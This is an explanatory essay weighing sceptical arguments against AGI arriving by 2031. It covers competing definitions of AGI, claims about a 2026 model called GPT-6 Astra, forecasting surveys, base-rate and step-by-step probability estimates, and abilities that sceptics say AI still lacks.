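# Is human-level AI unlikely in the near term? The sceptical arguments, and the surprises that combined technologies can bring

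## What would count as AGI comparable to a person, and when do people expect it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a capable person across nearly all cognitive work. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but isn't general, because it can do nothing else. AGI could do arithmetic, write a covering letter and learn an unfamiliar job while doing it. Many researchers have argued that such a system is not close, where "close" means within about five years, or by the end of 2031. The usual reply is that technologies combine in ways nobody foresaw, so forecasts based on known obstacles and trends can miss an early arrival.

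Disagreement about when AGI will arrive is partly about definitions. Two people who agree on every fact about today's AI can still give dates decades apart, because they require different levels of ability for AGI, or because one is dating its invention and the other its effects on the economy.

### The main definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is one of the best-known definitions, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes it alongside the company's latest claims. The definition uses paid work as its standard, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many of them make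 up "most".

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some older surveys used the term for machines that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The large 2023 survey of AI authors used a much stricter definition, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarises as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation. Respondents put the two milestones 69 years apart, although their definitions nearly coincide, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

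A stricter comparison is with the best people in each field. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group known for its short timelines, use the label "top-human-expert-dominating AI" for systems that match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system could do the work of a typical accountant, lawyer and programmer and still fall well short of this standard. The definition leaves out manual work, which full automation of labour includes.

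Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrowed their yardstick from the psychological testing of people. AGI for them is AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test results rise and fall together, and take ten broad abilities from it:

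- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth ten points. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, three points for speed, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

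The total can mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues say so themselves: a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a score that penalises unevenness, by varying an exponent p in the average. If a₁ to a₁₀ are the shares of the available points that a model earns on the ten abilities, a general form of the average is

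((a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = ½, the same ten results give 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so the single zero for memory storage makes the whole score zero. Whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it therefore depends on how much strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. This problem rarely arises when people assess one another, because a healthy adult who reads and calculates well can also remember what happened last week.

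Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that they measure human-level AI, not what they call economy-level AI. They compare an AI with one educated adult, a far lower standard than the combined know-how of every profession. They do not treat their score as a predictor of automation, and an AI could reach 100% while most jobs stayed as they were.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract,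 referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

Neither executive named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, and researchers have no generally accepted test. The evidence for Astra is still strong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goals without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs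 the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* argued that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. By the loosest definition, AGI arrived with the first large language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning that those models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field of AGI research, would not call today's systems AGI because they must read the whole internet to learn what a person learns from far less.

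Aguilera Briones ran this comparison systematically on evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human-style abilities or efficiency in learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Astra has since greatly weakened the objection based on skill-learning. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private problems in an earlier ARC-AGI test. The economic question remains unresolved because test scores cannot show whether employers have stopped hiring.

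Because the definition of HLMI covers "every task", one persistent kind of failure is enough to rule it out, and such failures are easy to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading and lighter models on 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly at a single attempt, but the top five averaged 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An employer might well accept these failures in an assistant that also does research mathematics, but they are hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of "matches a capable person across nearly all cognitive work". By that definition, the September claims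 were premature, though such claims are no longer absurd.

### Invention, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that a forecast of "AGI" can refer to. First, a system with human-level ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms and the public adopt it in ordinary products and workflows. Some time after that, its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

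The events of 2026 show how the first two can differ, since an AI system had an ability while the public had no access to that system. OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing, then released it first to a limited group of organisations. In the same month, the company disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society recounts that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

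It is uncertain how long the later steps will take. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electric power, because owners had to rebuild their plants around it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help to organise its own deployment. The sceptical arguments about near-term AGI mostly concern when the system will first exist, so evidence about slow adoption bears on them only indirectly.

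### How to read a timeline

In AI, a timeline is a forecast of when some milestone will arrive. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, but newspapers tend to print a single year. That year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

The hazard rate makes this concrete. It is the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is h in every year, the chance that the event occurs within n years is

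1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

A forecaster who, at the end of 2026, puts the median date for AGI at the end of 2040 gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 14 years. If the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, assuming it hasn't already, is constant, that chance is about 4.8%. This implies an 18% chance of AGI before 2031 and 22% by the end of that year. If the yearly chance instead starts near zero and rises steadily, the same median implies about 5.5% before 2031 and 8.5% by the end of it. Two forecasters can therefore share a median and still differ by a factor of two or three about the near term, so a sceptic who cites only a distant median has not made a definite claim about the next five years.

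Real forecasts have this shape. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant hazard rate of just under 3% a year reproduces both figures closely and implies roughly a one-in-five chance by 2031. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition with 32 others, gave a much steeper forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He put the chance that a company releases a model with a score above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. This implies a hazard rate of about 19% a year up to 2028 and 37% a year in the two years after. In a later note on the essay, Khoja said he was more confident in these numbers after seeing newer models.

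To estimate when AGI might arrive, forecasters often extrapolate something they can measure. One such quantity is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when enough compute would be available to match benchmarks drawn from biology, such as the capacity of the human brain, and arrived at a median around 2050. Later analysts who used similar methods with newer trends got central estimates near 2030. Another quantity is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of five hours still fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, a failure rate that employers would not accept from a person.

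Compute is another reason to think the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, could rise and then fall. The AI industry has grown by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. At current rates, it will be using a huge fraction of the world's supply of these by 2032. For that reason, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, regards 2028 to 2032 as decisive. Someone who accepts this could think AGI is fairly likely by 2031, but a long way off if it hasn't arrived by then.

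### The spread of forecasts

| Milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) | Sarma and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour, same surveys | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) | Sarma and colleagues |
| AGI, Metaculus forecasters | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) | Sarma and colleagues |
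| Score above 95% on the ten abilities, Khoja's estimate | none | end of 2028 (in 2025) | Khoja and Hiscott |

Every median forecast that can be compared with an earlier one has moved closer, some by decades. The dates themselves are harder to trust than the direction of the change. The 69-year gap between the median forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour shows how strongly the phrasing of a question affects the answer, even among specialists. Forecasters have also long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the forecast, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. The 2023 median for HLMI, which was 24 years away at the time, fits this pattern. That forecast is also three years old, a long time in this field, and its respondents had seen neither GPT-5 nor Astra.

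Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, updates its forecast much faster. The site must be able to settle each question, so it replaces "AGI" with a list of checkable feats, which sets a lower bar than many definitions do. It has run two such questions. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the forecast on the weaker one was January 2026. On the stronger one, the median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 over the following year, according to 80,000 Hours. By late February 2026 it was April 2033, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. Swings of two years within one year suggest that the forecasts reflect mood as well as evidence.

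A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 2025, asked about AI's effects as well as its abilities. The median expert expected AI to rank with the technology of the century by 2040, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of celebrated open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Less than a year later, OpenAI disclosed its model's formally verified proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

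Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two of the most prominent sceptics, have also shortened their forecasts. Both once thought that an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. 80,000 Hours, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, reports that they now put it about ten years away. Someone who is sceptical in 2026 about near-term AGI may therefore still expect it in the late 2030s and, by the arithmetic above, should allow some real chance of it by 2031.

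### An early sceptical case, and the reply to it

In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal set out three reasons to think human-level AI was fairly unlikely within 20 years, or before about 2040. First, experts disagreed widely and had no consensus that it was coming soon. Second, progress had depended on growing compute, and that growth would probably slow before AI got close to human level. Third, the methods of the day, above all deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from huge amounts of data, might have fundamental limits or need more data than anyone could supply.

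It is too early to call Bergal's prediction wrong, because the period it covers has more than 13 years left, but some of the reasons for it have held up better than others. Expert opinion has shifted far towards earlier dates, so it now supports the sceptical case much less. The compute shortage has not yet stopped the growth. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, its largest training run to date, and the concern is now about the early 2030s. Doubts about method have held up best. During 2025 many forecasters lengthened their timelines after seeing that models trained to reason about mathematics and code did not become equally good at messier jobs, such as organising an event, and did not learn from experience as a new employee does.

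The argument from unforeseen combinations is that progress could continue even if each of these obstacles is real. Someone who expects progress to stall because each known method has limits has left out what the methods can do together, and what they can do with tools nobody yet considers relevant. In a modest example from early 2026, timelines shortened again within weeks, and 80,000 Hours found no single breakthrough behind the change. The more likely cause was several incremental gains that compounded: better-chosen training data, more efficient learning algorithms, computing time spent where a question needed it, and better software around the models. Four improvements of 50% each make a fivefold gain if they multiply, though none looks dramatic alone. But there may also be unknown obstacles, and allowing for these as well as unknown combinations widens the range of plausible dates in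 both directions. How much probability should move to the years before 2031 depends on how often such combinations turn up and how quickly they take effect.

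## Do base rates and step-by-step estimates make near-term AGI improbable?

Two arguments that AGI is unlikely by 2031 require very little knowledge of AI. The first starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Researchers have tried to build human-level AI for 70 years without success, so the natural guess is that they will fail next year too. The second lists everything that has to happen before AGI arrives and multiplies the probabilities. Ten steps that each look fairly likely can have a joint chance below 1%. A sceptic can use either argument against the idea that technologies will combine in unforeseen ways, because neither depends on knowing which obstacle will hold AI back.

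### Early predictions and how they failed

Stories about overconfidence in AI usually begin with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded the field. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) suggested that ten men spend two months studying how machines might use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, rightly calls the organisers optimistic, but they promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, far less than human-level AI that summer.

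Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did forecast something like AGI when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960. On either date, the twenty years had run out by 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical settings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. This argument is weak, because people could keep a comparative advantage even over machines that outdid them at every job. They would have it in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest.

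The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his forecast for machine intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that in 1978 machines would become able to take on the hardest problems in science, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Other well-known examples of early forecasts are unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

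A 1972 survey is better evidence than any of these quotations, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to talk to magazines about it. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The roughly three in five who answered 50 years or less were too optimistic, but the rest may still be right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year after Dartmouth.

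Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace anecdotes with statistics. From 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts disagreed by 50 years or more and seemed to do no better than anyone else. The sample was small for such conclusions. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed, most of them made before the funding slump of the 1980s and 1990s, and the dates in the rest had not yet arrived.

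The comparison between experts and non-experts was also wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54% of those from AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers. AGI researchers, who presumably chose the field because they thought AGI was achievable, are therefore the most likely to place it about two decades away. MIRI, the research institute where Sotala worked, adds that people who expected AI soon were more likely to make public predictions.

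The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust any confident date. They are weaker evidence that AGI is still far off, because a repeated prediction of "within 20 years" will be wrong until AGI is actually 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also explain why we should expect people to be bad at predicting AGI. People develop sound judgement when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but AGI will arrive at most once, and the feedback comes decades after the forecast.

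They also distinguish between hard work, which managers can schedule fairly well, and insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been unsolved for over 150 years. They thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not close. Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the help of the company's model, Claude.

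### Predictions that AGI was not in sight

Forecasting is just as difficult for people who said that AGI was not coming. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI within ten years. He defined HLMI as a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Because he gave a date and a definition, his prediction could be checked when the ten years ended in mid-2026, and it was right.

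Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had written about AI since the 1970s, argued in Project Syndicate in February 2017 that AGI was "still a pipe dream" and "certainly not in our foreseeable future". She gave neither a base rate nor a step-by-step estimate. Nobody can score her prediction without knowing how far ahead she meant. If she meant ten years, she has been right so far.

Some of Boden's narrower claims are easier to judge. She expected AI to make legal and medical advice available cheaply to more people, and chatbots now offer both to anyone who asks, though not always reliably. She also thought that an AI could never match an appropriate human response in an emotional conversation about someone's memories, though it might manage "I'm sorry you're sad about that". Chatbots now respond to the details of what a person has told them, so this was wrong as a claim about behaviour.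 Her deeper objection was that the words would be meaningless coming from a machine, which no test of conversation can settle.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. Its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) described a revolution in deep learning but found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". That was a defensible description of January 2017. The report also said that the new methods might affect AGI "only modestly", which now looks wrong because every leading system that people compare with AGI is a deep neural network.

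JASON also gave an example of a question that no machine could then answer, which was whether a passer-by in a picture of a street musician would put money in the tip bag. Today's models can discuss such a scene, although their trouble with the steam on coffee mugs shows that they still interpret images unreliably. JASON had allowed for such progress, writing that deep learning might need only a large enough collection of data on human behaviour. It was too hopeful about self-driving cars, which it thought were held back more by policy than by technology. A later chapter of its report describes how snow and old lane markings could still confuse them.

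The sceptics of 2016 and 2017 have therefore been right about the date so far, but they were often wrong about what the existing methods could do. Being right about the date is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who says every year that AGI is more than ten years away will have a perfect record until ten years before it arrives.

### Turning the base rate into a probability

How much should 70 years of failure to build AGI lower the chance of success next year? In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He defined AGI as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter standard than matching a capable person.

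Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, a model that Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) sets out in diagrams. Suppose that the chance on the first trial was p. After n failed trials, the chance of success on the next is

1 / (n + 1/p).

A traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country can use the same rule to estimate the chance of rain on the next day. If she began with p at 1/2, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she thought the place was a desert and began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because she already expected ten dry days.

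An older version of the rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, always starts at 1/2. For AI this gives absurd results, including a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first ten years. Davidson's central choice was 1/300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years, so the chance for 2027 is 1/(70 + 300), or about 0.27%. Each further failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

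369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

or 97.4%. This leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Chance in the first year of research | Year by which AGI had an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2005 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

These numbers are low, but the years of failure contribute little to them. With p at 1/300, seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. As Davidson himself stresses, the scepticism comes almost entirely from the starting value. Here, that value amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take until 2255. A very low forecast needs a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and a sceptic has to defend that belief separately.

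Davidson defends his figure of 1/300 by comparing AGI with four other kinds of event. The yearly chance that an established scientific field succeeds in building something ambitious is about 1/300 on a cautious reading of history and 1/50 on an optimistic one. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough that the yearly chance for AGI should be below about 1/130. Scientific fields were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and since most of them will not arrive within a decade, the yearly chance for each should be under 1/100. The record for well-known mathematical conjectures suggests about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

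A sound base rate can become unreliable when circumstances change, as the figure for conjectures shows. At 1/170 a year, the Riemann hypothesis had about an 8% chance of being resolved between 2012 and 2026, so a forecaster in 2012 would have been sensible to call that unlikely. But the rate came from a period when only people worked on such problems, and it stopped being a good guide once AI could help.

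### Counting researchers or computers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. At these rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field.

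This multiplies the past failures as well as the future chances, but the result still rises because the 300 in the formula stays the same. Seventy years of failure count as about 174, and the next ten years count as about 25. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 25/(300 + 174 + 25), or 5%, nearly twice the figure from calendar years. The chance by the end of 2031 is about 2.6%.

The estimate rises further when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare compute with research, Davidson used OpenAI's work on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings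 of compute.

As of 2020, this gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson also gave weight to versions in which serious attempts began only when computers approached the capacity of the human brain. These versions exclude most of the early failures and brought his central estimate to 15%. The corresponding figures were 8% for researcher-years and 4% for calendar years. His overall estimate, which included some weight on AGI being impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

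The lower spending assumption is already out of date. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the 100,000 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra would cost $100 million in three weeks. But the same reasoning can favour the sceptic, since a compute shortage in the early 2030s would mean fewer trials each year.

### What would count as extraordinary evidence?

Davidson deliberately left out any judgement about how close AI already is to human level. Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, calls the general form of this thinking "default scepticism". On this view, crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually good evidence.

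The base rate lets us calculate how strong the evidence for near-term AGI would have to be. A 1.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 74. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't would multiply those odds by 20, raising the chance to 21%. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to be 74 times as likely, or about 38 times if we start from the 2.6% estimate based on researcher-years.

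Davidson warned in 2021 that his method gave too high a chance of AGI in the next few years, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near it. The correction needed for this is much smaller now. Williams lists the Riemann proof, the rapid growth in models' time horizons, and the better forecasting record of people who expected fast progress. All of this is more likely if AGI is near. But an AI could quite possibly prove famous theorems and still be unable to learn an office job, so evidence from mathematics alone probably doesn't justify raising the odds by a factor of 74.

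Williams applies default scepticism to a much bigger claim than AGI by 2031, namely that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass people at almost everything and transform the world within a few years. AGI alone is a smaller departure from experience, especially now that machines match people at so much cognitive work. Williams finds no decisive argument against even the bigger claim. The best objections concern how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction.

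### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the step-by-step argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance at between 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at a drug company and had correctly predicted in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be near the market by 2021.

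They require much more than the existence of AGI. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour, and be in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
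| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

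Several of these steps have little to do with whether AGI will exist. An AI that did all cognitive work very well but cost $1,000 an hour would fail the test, and so would one without a robot body. If we leave out cost, robots and mass production but keep Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers for the other steps, the probability of AGI by 2043 is roughly 9%.

Less than four years on, only parts of the list have been tested. AI has learned short tasks better than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Nobody has shown the same for a profession that takes years to learn, which was their main concern. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests why. None of the five derailments had stopped AI development by late 2026. If those risks are spread evenly over the 20 years, getting this far raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to about 46%.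 This barely changes the overall estimate, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the danger of war and regulation to increase as AGI came closer.

The cost of running an AGI is the most important number in the table and the hardest to test, because nobody knows how much computing an AGI will need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their guide and estimated that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They reckoned that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. But Davidson used his colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain's performance, which is at least 100,000 times lower and would close the whole gap. If the cost step were certain, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%.

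### Shared causes and alternative routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Their ten estimates give the same product, about 0.4%, as ten steps of 58% each. Ten steps of 79% would give about 10%. So if each estimate were about 20 percentage points too low, the final answer would be about 25 times too small.

Such an error may arise because, to judge the fourth step properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first three have already succeeded. It is much easier to imagine today's world with one problem solved, so the estimate ends up too close to what it would have been without the earlier successes. If companies had AGI that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, they could put millions of AI engineers to work on robots around the clock. A 60% chance of good robots looks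 low in that world, though factories would still take time to build.

Steps also succeed or fail together because they share causes. Suppose that AGI needs ten steps and each has a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In an "easy" world each step has a 95% chance, and in a "hard" world each has 25%. Taken alone, every step still has a 60% chance, but the joint chance is

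½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰,

which is about 30%. Nearly all of it comes from the easy world. The 50-fold difference arises because one success is evidence that the world is easy, and so makes the next success more likely.

Correctly conditioned probabilities would already include this effect. In the example, the first step has a 60% chance, the second has 80% if the first succeeds, the third has 90% if both do, and the later ones approach 95%. Multiplying those numbers gives the correct 30%. The multiplication is therefore sound, and the dispute is about whether people can estimate the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did condition properly. They assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world does today. Conditioning also lowered some of their numbers, since they thought governments would be more likely to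 regulate AGI, or go to war over it, once it seemed close.

A list of steps can also leave out other ways of reaching the goal. If each of ten independent steps has a second, equally good route, also with a 60% chance and independent of the first, the chance per step rises to 84% and the joint chance from 0.6% to 17%. Few backup routes will be that good or that independent, but unforeseen combinations could affect a forecast in this way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps general and did not assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption was that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. The reply is fair for algorithms but less convincing for learning, because an AI system that learns a job slowly can, unlike a person, then be copied a million times.

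AGI could be near even if it requires many separate achievements. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into several independent goals while holding the chance of success in the first 100 years of research at about 25%. As of 2020, this gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more goals makes success in the early decades almost impossible, so more of the probability falls in later decades, including the present one. He made no assumption about how many goals remained in 2020, and knowing that several did could have lowered the figures. A long list of requirements therefore makes AGI by 2031 improbable only if several are still unmet and hard to meet.

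## Which human abilities do sceptics say AI still lacks?

Sceptics usually defend a distant date for AGI by naming human abilities they say AI lacks, most often learning from a handful of examples, learning on the job, knowing things that nobody has written down, handling objects, understanding the physical world, and being reliable. Each objection contains two claims, that today's systems lack the ability and that today's training methods can't supply it. The release of one new model can refute the first claim. The second matters more to a forecast, because if it is true, waiting for bigger models won't help.

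### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he measures by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Someone who has practised a task ten thousand times may do it very well and still be slow to learn anything else. Large language models are hard to judge this way because their training text contains examples of almost every ordinary task. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that the industry's focus on ever-larger models blurred the distinction between memorised skill and general intelligence. The abstract of his talk, Chollet (2025), *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, states, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization."

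Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point in November 2025 by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He expected that a system that learns like a person was five to 20 years away.

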